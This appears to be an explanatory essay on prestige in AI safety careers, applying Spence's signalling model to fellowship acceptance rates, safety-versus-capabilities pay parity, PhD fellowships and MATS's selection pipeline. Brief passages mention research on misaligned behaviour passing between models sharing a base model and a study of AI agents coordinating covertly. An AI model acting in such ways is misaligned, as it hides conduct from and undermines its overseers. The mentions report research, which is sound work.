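# Selective fellowships and equal pay as marks of prestige in AI safety careers

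## How selectivity and pay can signal status

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find, measure or reduce their dangers. Alignment research is the part concerned with a system's goals and behavior. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more capable. It includes pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, and most reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ both safety and capabilities researchers.

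Safety research covers a wide range of work. At Anthropic, an interpretability team studies how language models work internally, and the Frontier Red Team stress-tests systems to learn the full extent of what they can do. Research fellows at Anthropic had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, but only when both models came from the same base model.

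Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether models really are aligned and how well the training methods work). It puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training, under alignment capabilities. That technique also makes money, and Anthropic acknowledges that people in the field often argue over whether it was safety research, though the company thinks it was. The dispute matters for pay because an employer may value a safety researcher for improving a product as well as for reducing a danger.

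In AI safety, a fellowship is a funded, fixed-term research place won by application. Some fellowships support students during a PhD, and others are full-time for several months. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers, runs a full-time one. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort it had planned until then. For the twelve-week winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

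A place on a selective fellowship may also be valuable for what other people infer from it. Economists call something a signal if it is costly or hard to obtain and others infer from it a quality they cannot see directly. A credential is a signal that employers and peers recognise by name, such as a degree or a well-known fellowship. Whether safety work now supplies credentials depends on three separate questions: whether a programme is hard to enter, whether entry shows ability, and whether entry changes a career. A programme that chose its fellows by lottery from 10,000 applicants would be very hard to enter, but entry would show nothing about ability. It might still change careers if employers did not know about the lottery.

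### Spence's model

The standard theory of credentials comes from the economist Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for his work on signalling. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until well after hiring. The employer therefore has to judge applicants by their visible traits. Applicants cannot change some of these, such as age, but they can change others at a cost, and Spence used the word "signal" only for the traits they can change. His main example was education, whose cost included time and mental strain as well as fees.

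A signal can only separate strong applicants from weak ones if it costs the strong less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would face the same choice and make it the same way, and the employer would learn nothing. Let B be the benefit of holding the signal, c_strong its cost to a strong candidate and c_weak its cost to a weak one. The signal separates the two when

c_strong < B < c_weak.

In Spence's example, a weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a strong worker is worth 2. Employers pay people what they appear to be worth, so B, the gain from passing as strong, is 1. An amount y of education costs a weak worker y and a strong worker y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else, only strong workers get the education, because it costs them 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1, while it would cost weak workers 1.5. Employers then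 find that their educated recruits are worth 2, so they keep the rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also separate the two groups.

Education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 units raises the cost to strong workers from 0.55 to 0.95 without improving the sorting. If half of all workers are strong, employers who see no signal would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than either group keeps under the 1.5-unit threshold (1.25 for the strong, 1 for the weak). Strong workers gain from signalling only when they are scarce enough. If they were one worker in ten, for example, the wage without signals would be 1.1, less than the 1.25 they keep by signalling.

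Spence also found stable outcomes in which an education requirement carries no information. If half of workers are strong, the required level is below 0.5, and employers assume that anyone below that level is weak, then everyone meets the requirement. Employers never hire anyone without the education, so they never see evidence against their assumption. A lab that hired only former fellows could keep a mistaken view of everyone else for the same reason.

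The inequality also connects selectivity with pay, because higher salaries can make a credential harder to earn without making it more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fellowship is worth $50,000 to whoever gets it, mostly through better-paid work afterwards. A strong candidate needs $20,000 worth of time to prepare and a weak candidate needs $80,000 worth, so only the strong candidate prepares. If salaries in the field then rise and the fellowship becomes worth $100,000, the weak candidate prepares too. To separate the two again, the programme has to raise its standard until the weak candidate would need more than $100,000 worth of time. The strong candidate, who still needs a quarter as much, must then spend more than $25,000 worth.

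Fellowships differ from Spence's model in that workers in the model can choose to get an education, whereas a panel decides which applicants get a fellowship. If the application takes a day, worth perhaps $500, and the place is worth $50,000, anyone with better than a 1% chance of getting in gains on average by applying. A quick first stage therefore deters few weaker applicants by itself, and the panel's tests have to screen out the rest.

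AI has made the first stages of selection even easier for applicants. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers put much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the older market without written signals, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One-off coding jobs differ greatly from research posts, so the direction of the result probably carries over better than its size.

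On the same platform, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced. Employers turned to work histories instead. That shift fits the theory in Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, which distinguishes written output from evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. When imitation gets easier, strong applicants may have to produce far more writing to stand out, or rely on the trial. Three months of research under a mentor is much like such a trial, so a completed fellowship could gain value as a credential as the application essay becomes less useful. But Vaccari assumes that candidates do the trial without AI, which becomes less realistic as AI agents do more of a fellow's project.

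### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The acceptance rate is the number of offers divided by the number of applications. It is the figure people cite most often to show that a programme is selective, but it is a poor guide to what the programme's participants are like.

Suppose a fellowship receives 1,000 applications and makes 100 offers, an acceptance rate of 10%. The next year it advertises more widely and receives another 1,000 applications, all weak, so the panel admits the same 100 people. The rate has dropped to 5%, but the fellows are no better. If the extra applicants had been strong, they might have taken 60 of the places from weaker candidates, and the rate would still have been 5%.

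The acceptance rate also depends on which applications are counted. In summer 2026, 126 offers were 5.7% of all applications but about 16% of those that reached the final stage, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

In *Recruit to Reject?*, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) studied Harvard's growing applicant pool, using records made public in a lawsuit over its admissions. Harvard sent more than 114,000 recruitment letters for a class to which it admitted 2,047 students, and many recipients had almost no chance of getting in. Between the classes of 2008 and 2012, the African American share of applicants rose from 6.4% to 10.1%. The growth came from applicants with lower test scores, and the African American share of admitted students hardly changed. The admission rate for African American applicants fell from 12.9% for the class of 2009 to 6.2% for the class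 of 2016. Two of the three economists had worked for the organisation that sued Harvard. Their paper acknowledges that colleges recruit widely for several reasons, including to diversify the pool, but recruiting applicants who are unlikely to get in lowers the admission rate whatever the reason.

An acceptance rate can also fall because a programme chooses not to grow. Yale had 1,346 first-year students in 1979 and 1,360 in 2015, while applications rose from 9,331 to 30,932, so places fell from about 14 per hundred applications to about 4 (Blair and Smetters, 2019). *Why Don't Elite Colleges Expand Supply?* attributes this pattern to colleges competing on prestige, measured by how selective they are relative to one another. When a college cares enough about prestige, higher demand leads it to admit a smaller share of applicants. The paper's model reproduces the falling rates at elite colleges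 only when it includes prestige. A fellowship whose prestige depended on rejecting applicants would have the same incentive to stay small, though MATS has been adding places.

A writer at Econlib suggested the median test score of rejected applicants as a better statistic for colleges. A college that regularly turns away people with very high scores must be choosing among strong candidates, and it cannot fake that through mass advertising. The equivalent for a fellowship would be a measure of how good its rejected applicants are.

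### Sorting, training and advertising

A selective programme can pick out people who are already able and make them visible to employers. It can also train them to be better researchers, and it can advertise its field to outsiders, some of whom would never otherwise have thought of working in it.

In Spence's example, education only sorts workers and does not make them more productive. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, emphasizes training. He says researchers take a long time to develop and often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, who pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. If he is right, a fellowship would be worth running even if employers had never heard of it.

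MATS advertised its summer 2026 program on a mailing list for language researchers. It mentioned a $15,000 stipend and more than 7,800 citations to participants' papers, and said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Readers of that list had skills the field could use but no particular reason to be following AI safety. Such advertising also affects people who never get a place. Some will go into safety work by another route, and others may take the rejection as a judgment of their ability and leave.

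The 80% figure does not distinguish the effect of training from the effect of selecting people who would have worked in safety anyway. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If 80 of 100 fellows later take jobs in safety and 70 would have done so anyway, the programme moved ten people into the field; if only 20 would have, it moved 60. Nobody can observe what the fellows would have done without the programme, so researchers compare them with similar people who did not take part. The best comparison group is usually near-miss applicants, whom the panel rejected just below the cutoff and who therefore resemble the fellows just above it. If researchers compared fellows with all rejected applicants, they would credit the programme with differences in ability that existed before it began.

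### Two readings of high pay

In Spence's model, employers pay people what they expect them to be worth. On that view, when a frontier lab offers a safety researcher $400,000 a year, outsiders can infer that the company values the work at least that much. Safety then looks like a serious part of the business, and an ambitious graduate can choose it without seeming to settle for less.

Equal pay is weaker evidence that a lab values safety than it seems. A lab may want safety researchers because their methods improve its products, as training on human feedback did, or because employing them helps its reputation. It may also have little choice about the salary. Someone who can run large experiments on language models could do capabilities research for a competitor, so a lab that wants that person to work on safety has to match the competitor's offer. The salary then reflects how scarce the skill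 is, and is little evidence of how much the lab cares about the safety work.

High pay can also be read the opposite way, because it attracts people who want money, whatever they think of the work. Suppose 50 capable researchers would take a safety post at $150,000 because they care about safety, and another 200, equally capable, would come only for $400,000. Raising the salary to $400,000 would cut the share of applicants who care about safety from 100% to 20%.

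This is Spence's inequality applied to motive. Accepting $250,000 less than one could earn elsewhere is a smaller sacrifice for somebody who badly wants to do the work, so low pay separates the committed from the rest. A higher salary removes that signal, and the employer then has to judge motives in interviews, where applicants can easily claim to care. But low pay also turns away committed people with debts or families to support. The two readings can both be true of the same job, since the employer may value the work highly and attract many people who do not. Experiments in other professions have tested how much pay changes the mix of applicants.

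### What pay parity means

Comparing safety salaries with capabilities salaries avoids part of this difficulty. If both kinds of researcher could do either job, a difference in their pay at the same lab suggests which work the lab values more, or at least which it finds harder to staff. Pay parity means equal pay for safety and capabilities researchers of the same seniority at the same employer. However, people who say that a lab has parity may be relying on any of three comparisons.

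The pay band is the easiest measure of pay to check. It is the lowest and highest annual salary printed in a job advertisement, usually without equity. Jobs with the same band can still pay differently. For example, a lab could advertise both safety and capabilities research jobs at $300,000 to $500,000, then start safety researchers at $330,000 and capabilities researchers with the same experience at $470,000.

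Equal pay at equal seniority means that safety and capabilities researchers at the same level receive the same pay. Safety researchers can still earn less on average if most of a lab's safety posts are junior and most of its capabilities posts are senior.

The most demanding comparison is of total compensation, which includes salary, bonus and equity. Two researchers of the same rank might each have a salary of $400,000, while one also receives $200,000 a year in shares and the other $1 million, bringing their total compensation to $600,000 and $1.4 million. At a company whose value is rising quickly, the shares can be worth more than the salary and bonus combined, and job advertisements usually leave them out.

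## PhD fellowships for AI safety

Most PhD students in science and engineering at American universities earn their stipend by teaching or by working on a supervisor's research grant. A fellowship pays them without requiring either. Since 2018, at least four funders have offered fellowships for AI safety or closely related research, and three of the four programmes had apparently stopped or paused by late 2026.

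### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chose its first class of AI fellows in 2018. It took seven machine learning students from more than 180 applicants, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. It selected them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects central to their research. Similar notices followed for each class from 2019 to 2022.

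| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | about 3.9% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | about 4.6% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | about 2.6% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | unpublished | unknown | $1,840,000 |

Open Philanthropy's programme accepted about one applicant in forty in its first four years. The number of applicants barely changed between 2020 and 2021, but the acceptance rate fell by more than half because Open Philanthropy cut the class from ten to four. It may have thought the applicants were weaker that year, or it may have had less money for the programme. The lower acceptance rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the 2021 fellows met a higher standard than the 2020 fellows.

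In October 2021, Open Philanthropy offered current and incoming students a $40,000 annual stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Support lasted up to five years, with a chance of renewal. Students who already had funding could also apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them, so Open Philanthropy evidently thought that membership had value apart from the money.

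Most of Open Philanthropy's fellows were not AI safety researchers, according to Catherine Olsson, who worked on the programme. She was replying to a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had counted them as early-career safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable. It was betting that very strong machine learning students would take the long-term risks seriously once they had the money and each other's company.

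Open Philanthropy listed no class of fellows after 2022, and it seems to have made no public statement about ending the programme. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, can still pay for a PhD through its *Career development and transition funding*, which accepts applications all year from people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. Cecil Abungu, who used one of these grants to study law and AI at Cambridge, said that without it he would probably have had to take other work to finance the degree.

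These grants may do as much for research as the old fellowship did, but they do less for a student's standing. They have no fixed number of places and no annual class. The funder also warns that it may turn down promising people who have equivalent support elsewhere, so a grant is partly evidence that the student needed the money. Coefficient Giving had already made a similar change with the Century Fellowship, a two-year award for people early in their careers that paid at least $100,000 a year. *The Century Fellowship* explains that the programme closed in 2023 because shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases. The same reasoning may apply to the AI fellowship, though the funder gave it only for the Century Fellowship.

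### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of advanced AI, runs a PhD fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The money matches Open Philanthropy's 2021 offer: five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 17 fellows, with eight in the class of 2022, two in each of the next three years and three in 2026. (An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's list put one of the 2026 fellows in 2023.)

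The institute has not published applicant numbers with these names, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Two places a year could mean strong competition or a shortage of suitable applicants.

Five of the eight fellows from 2022 were also in Open Philanthropy's class of that year, and the two funders split the cost of supporting them. Counting anyone in both programmes once, the two have named 52 people in nine years, less than half the size of MATS's summer 2026 cohort.

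The Buterin fellowship puts much more weight on commitment than Open Philanthropy's did. Applicants must plan to work on AI existential safety. The institute defines this as research on how AI could cause human extinction or another permanent catastrophe, and technical research that could make such an outcome very unlikely. Work that makes AI systems more competent in general counts only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk.

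Fellows must also promise to give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. The promise applies to any company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. The promise covers jobs on their safety teams, and the institute sets no end date for the donations.

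A fellow who joined one of these labs on $400,000 a year would have to give away $200,000 of it annually, while one who became a professor would owe nothing. The award therefore costs much more for a student who wants it as a route to a lab salary than for one who hopes to stay in academia, so accepting it is some evidence of motive, as in Spence's model. The evidence is imperfect because a fellow can avoid the cost by waiting two years, and the condition will also put off committed students who think the most useful safety research happens inside the labs.

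The institute took no applications in autumn 2026. It has paused the programme to reconsider its direction and has given no date for reopening.

### OpenAI's graduate fellowship

In December 2023 OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to fund research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Most of the programme was for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, but it also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience of alignment research, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to alignment.

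OpenAI advised applicants to describe clearly and briefly their background, their plan and its importance for alignment. It asked winners to send a short progress email every quarter and to make their results public at the end. In return, it offered office hours with its researchers and access to an online workspace shared with them. It did not state how many applicants or places the graduate fellowship had.

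University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), an announcement from a recipient, put the acceptance rate for OpenAI's Fast Grants below 2%. This is the closest available figure for graduate students, but it covers the whole programme, and their rate could have been higher or lower. OpenAI had also promised a simple application and a reply within four weeks, which would have encouraged applications with little chance of success. Oxford's grant funded the research of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose ideas formed the core of the proposal, but the university presented it as the department's achievement and gave the acceptance rate in the announcement's second sentence.

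OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship after the first year if it went well, but it dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, and no second round seems to have followed. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship that began in September 2026 is a separate programme of about five months, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reported.

### A newer award for cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on problems that arise when several AI systems, or AI systems and groups of people, interact. Some of this is clearly safety research, such as one current fellow's study of how AI agents might coordinate covertly. Other projects are less directly related to safety, and the foundation generally won't fund work on aligning a single AI system with a single person, which is what many people mean by alignment.

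The Cooperative AI Foundation named 16 PhD fellows from 177 applications in January 2025 (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). A year later it named 14 from 240 (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). The acceptance rate fell from 9.0% to 5.8%. If the foundation had named 16 again, the rate would have been 6.7%, so most of the fall came from the extra applications. Both times the foundation judged applicants on the likely impact of their proposed research, academic excellence and commitment to the subject.

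Applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship provide a CV, a two-page proposal, two references and a few short answers. Fellows get budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, access to the foundation's researchers, and publicity for their work. Only applicants in the top 1%, which would have been two or three people in 2026, also receive money to live on, so for most fellows the award is mainly a title with some useful budgets and contacts. The living support lasts up to three years and only tops up a student's existing stipend to $40,000. A student on $25,000 would get $15,000, and one on $45,000 would get nothing towards living costs, though the foundation encourages such students to apply for the other benefits.

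### Comparison with ordinary PhD funding

The best-known general award for American science students is the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship. It pays the student $37,000 a year and the university $16,000 a year towards tuition and fees, a total of $159,000 over the three years of the award. Ordinary university stipends are roughly $30,000 to $45,000 a year in many science departments and about $50,000 or more at a few rich private universities.

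In 2021, Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid $40,000 a year, clearly more than the NSF's $34,000 and what most departments paid. The Future of Life Institute was still offering $40,000 in its autumn 2025 round, after several years of high inflation. That is only $3,000 more than the current NSF stipend, and students at the richest universities would take a pay cut unless their university made up the difference. The fellowship's bigger advantage now is its length, since its five years of support can cover a whole American PhD, while the NSF pays for only three.

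OpenAI's fellowship offered a $75,000 stipend, about twice the NSF's, plus another $75,000 for computing and research. The research money would have let a student run experiments that many university labs could not afford. NVIDIA awarded up to $60,000 each to ten PhD students for 2026–27, in a fellowship that covers all areas of computing relevant to its products. OpenAI's funding covered only one year of a doctorate, so a student would soon have needed another source.

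All of these stipends are far below the salaries that frontier labs advertise. A student who wanted only money would earn more by leaving university for a job, so if doctoral awards draw ambitious people to safety, the stipend is probably not the reason.

### How a doctoral award gives a student standing

One benefit of a fellowship is independence. A student who lives on a supervisor's grant usually has to work on the grant's topic, and teaching takes time away from research. Coefficient Giving counts either restriction as a reason to fund someone who already has a stipend. OpenAI hoped to go further by paying the computing money directly to students instead of their universities, so that the students could decide how to use it. Outside money probably also helps a student find a supervisor, since a professor can take on a fully funded student at little cost. The Future of Life Institute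 refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

Open Philanthropy also published a biography of every fellow and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to meet one another and other researchers. Students could get to know future colleagues this way even if nobody in their department worked on AI risk or their supervisor thought the subject was fringe.

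A PhD fellowship also adds a line to the student's CV that academics are used to seeing. It matters mainly to academics because of when students win it. Someone who gets a fellowship at the start of a PhD may not look for a permanent job for five years, and until then the people judging them are mostly possible supervisors and the panels for other prizes. By the time an employer is interested, the student has papers and code to show, and a selection panel's old decision adds little. A short full-time fellowship, by contrast, often comes just before a job search, and the fellow's mentor may work for an employer that is hiring.

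The audiences overlap. In Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), a university department celebrated a student's place on a company's fellowship, and his supervisor called it a significant honor. Three of the 14 students in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 class mention MATS in their biographies. Doctoral fellows also go to the labs. Collin Burns, from Open Philanthropy's 2021 class, contributed to OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment grants less than three years later. The Future of Life Institute's rule about lab salaries also suggests that not all of its fellows stay in universities.

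### Later careers of the 2018 class

Open Philanthropy's first fellows have had time to finish their degrees and establish themselves, and at least three have done well in quite different kinds of work.

Aditi Raghunathan is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making machine learning systems reliable. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists her Open Philanthropy fellowship alongside a Google PhD fellowship and a Stanford thesis prize. She later won one of the 126 Sloan Research Fellowships awarded to early-career scholars in 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows*.

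Chris Maddison, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, also mentions the fellowship in *Biography*, just before a best paper award. Maddison's stated current interests are learning from scarce data and building AI for medicine and biology. Michael Janner went to OpenAI and describes the work there as language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. That sounds closer to capabilities research than to safety, though reinforcement learning can serve either.

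The fellowship did not commit its winners to safety. Three careers out of seven are too few to show what share of the class stayed in safety, and we can't tell from them what the award changed. Raghunathan was already working on provably reliable machine learning when Open Philanthropy chose her. Maddison already had his best paper award, worked at DeepMind and had been a founding member of the team behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Noam Brown, also in the class, had helped create Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Ruth Fong had been a Rhodes Scholar.

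The panel clearly picked able people, but anyone reading these CVs in 2018 could have seen their ability without the fellowship, because conferences, companies and other scholarships had already recognised them. The fellows may have given the award more prestige than they got from it. An employer or a university would have learned more from the award about a fellow with fewer achievements, such as Janner, who was just finishing his bachelor's degree.

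The applicants who narrowly missed the small 2021 class are an unusually good comparison group for measuring the fellowship's effect. If applicants were about as strong as in 2020, those ranked fifth to tenth in 2021 would have won places the year before and missed out only because the class was smaller. However, six people are too few for a firm answer, and the class notices list only the winners.

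## MATS: how it selects fellows and what its scores predict

MATS runs fellowships in Berkeley and London. The name first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. MATS provides fellows with a supervisor as well as money, whereas students on a PhD fellowship have to find their own supervisor. The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows, and that autumn MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

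### What mentors do and what fellows receive

Each mentor, or small group of mentors, leads a "stream" of projects on one research agenda and chooses its fellows. MATS says fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get past obstacles. Some mentors assign the project and others let fellows propose one. In the "megastream", mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations share a group of fellows. Dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and the fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences.

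The winter 2027 stipend is $6,400 a month, up from about $5,400 a month in summer 2026 ($15,000 for 12 weeks). MATS also raised the computing budget from $12,000 for the whole programme to up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and up to $16,000 a month in technical ones. Over a full year, the winter stipend would come to $76,800, nearly twice the $40,000 that the main PhD fellowships in AI safety paid. MATS fellows also get free housing and food.

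The raise only returns the stipend to its summer 2023 level, when fellows received $40 an hour, or $6,400 for four 40-hour weeks. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) explains why the rate then fell to $30. The alumni MATS surveyed would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average, and 35% would have done so without pay. The saving paid for about 18 more fellows. The survey could not reach people who had stayed away because of the stipend, though MATS had heard of one.

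One of the alumni who would have come unpaid still thought the high stipend was useful as an honest signal of "a serious programme that expects to get serious people".

After the main programme, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. More than 80% of those who apply get it, so nearly all of the selection happens at entry.

### The acceptance rate since 2022

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, 4.3% in summer 2025 and 5.7% in summer 2026. These figures don't all count the same thing, but the rate has still fallen over the long run, though not steadily.

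| Cohort | Accepted | Applications counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 fellows | about 94 (implied by the rate) | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 fellows | 429 | 15% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 fellows | 878 completed | 8.8% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 fellows | about 2,280 at the first stage (implied by the rate) | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 fellows | 1,454 completed | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 | at least 117 offers | 1,296 completed | at least 9.0% |
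| Summer 2026 | 126 offers | 2,203 at the first stage | 5.7% |

Summer 2025 has two acceptance rates because many people started an application but didn't finish it. The 4.3% rate counts everyone at the first stage. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports 98 fellows, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications, so the rate among completed applications is 6.7%.

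The 5.7% acceptance rate for summer 2026 suggests that MATS became easier to enter if compared with the earlier 4.3%, but harder if compared with 6.7%. The rise from 4.3% reflects slightly fewer first-stage applicants than the year before and more places. The comparison with 4.3% seems fairer because both rates count applicants from the first form, but MATS lists the 2026 applications alongside completed applications from earlier years.

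The acceptance rate also varies between winter and summer. MATS accepted 77 people for winter 2024–25, or 8.8% of completed applications. The rate fell to 6.7% the next summer, then rose to at least 9.0% in winter 2026. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports 117 offers that winter among applicants who had taken a coding test. Fewer people apply for the winter cohorts, probably because students are free in the summer. Someone who only wanted the credential would do better to apply for winter.

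Places grew about fourfold between summer 2022 and summer 2026, while applications grew more than twentyfold, so the acceptance rate fell. Some of the demand came from repeat applicants, who made up about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

A single acceptance rate for the whole programme also leaves out large differences between mentors. In winter 2023–24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to Rocket and colleagues, but their fellows can all list the same fellowship on their CVs.

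### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Until 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added some central review for the winter 2026 cohort, then centralised the early stages in summer 2026. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the remaining applications against a rubric, and the highest-scoring went on to the streams. Mentors reviewed these, often set interviews or work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS published the number of applicants who passed each stage.

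| Stage reached | People | Share of the previous stage | Chance of an offer from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached mentors' streams | 804 | 36.5% of all applicants, 40.4% of the previous stage | 15.7% |
| Got a test, an interview or other serious attention from a stream | 519 | 64.6% | 24.3% |
| On at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 36.4% | 66.7% |
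| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | |

The first screen removed one applicant in ten. The scoring stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants, so most rejections were based on scores from a language model, and mentors looked at about a third of the applicants. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write their applications unless a particular test allows it.

Offer rates also varied by track. Applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS made offers to 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, and 2.2% of those who chose computing infrastructure.

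For the empirical track, MATS combined its scores into one number, which MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out (MATS numbers its cohorts, and summer 2026 was 10.0):

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. For example, an applicant who scored 3 for research, 2 for machine learning, 4 for software, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills would get 2.8 for technical execution. Their composite score would be 2.93 if their research was directly relevant and 2.33 if it was distant. An excellent physicist could therefore score lower than a fairly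 good AI researcher. This is reasonable for a three-month project, but it means that the composite measures preparation as well as ability.

MATS also asked applicants to rank various AI risks and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth made it onto a stream's ranking of applicants, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made almost no difference. The process therefore favours people who share the field's view of which dangers matter most. A close match is weak evidence of motive, though, because an ambitious applicant could learn the expected order from a few hours' reading.

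One successful applicant for autumn 2026 described the process in *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*. It took them 35 to 40 hours, and the first form took only two of those, so most of the work falls on people who have already passed the early stages. The applicant had no machine learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them.

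### Who published the 2026 analysis

Most of what outsiders can know about this process comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is separate from MATS's main website and names no author, but someone inside MATS almost certainly produced it. It uses individual application records and mentors' private ratings from several cohorts, and was meant to help design selection for autumn 2026. One part mentions a colleague, Sanyu, who had re-sorted old applications, and MATS's staff list includes a Sanyu who runs the application process.

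The technical notes also mention an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so an AI agent probably did much of the work. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables, and the tables are safer to rely on. For example, in one summary the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grows, but in the table beside it the share falls from 44% to 35%.

MATS has an interest in looking like a good judge of talent, but many of the results are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

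### What the composite score predicts

MATS evaluated its scores with a statistic called AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Scores no better than a coin toss have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUC of 1. For example, if two successful applicants scored 3.0 and 2.5, and three unsuccessful ones scored 2.7, 2.0 and 1.5, there are six ways to pair a successful applicant with an unsuccessful one. The successful applicant has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

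MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures how well the composite predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant, whether or not an offer followed. The AUC was 0.82 for the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, but only 0.68 among the 791 who applied to particular streams.

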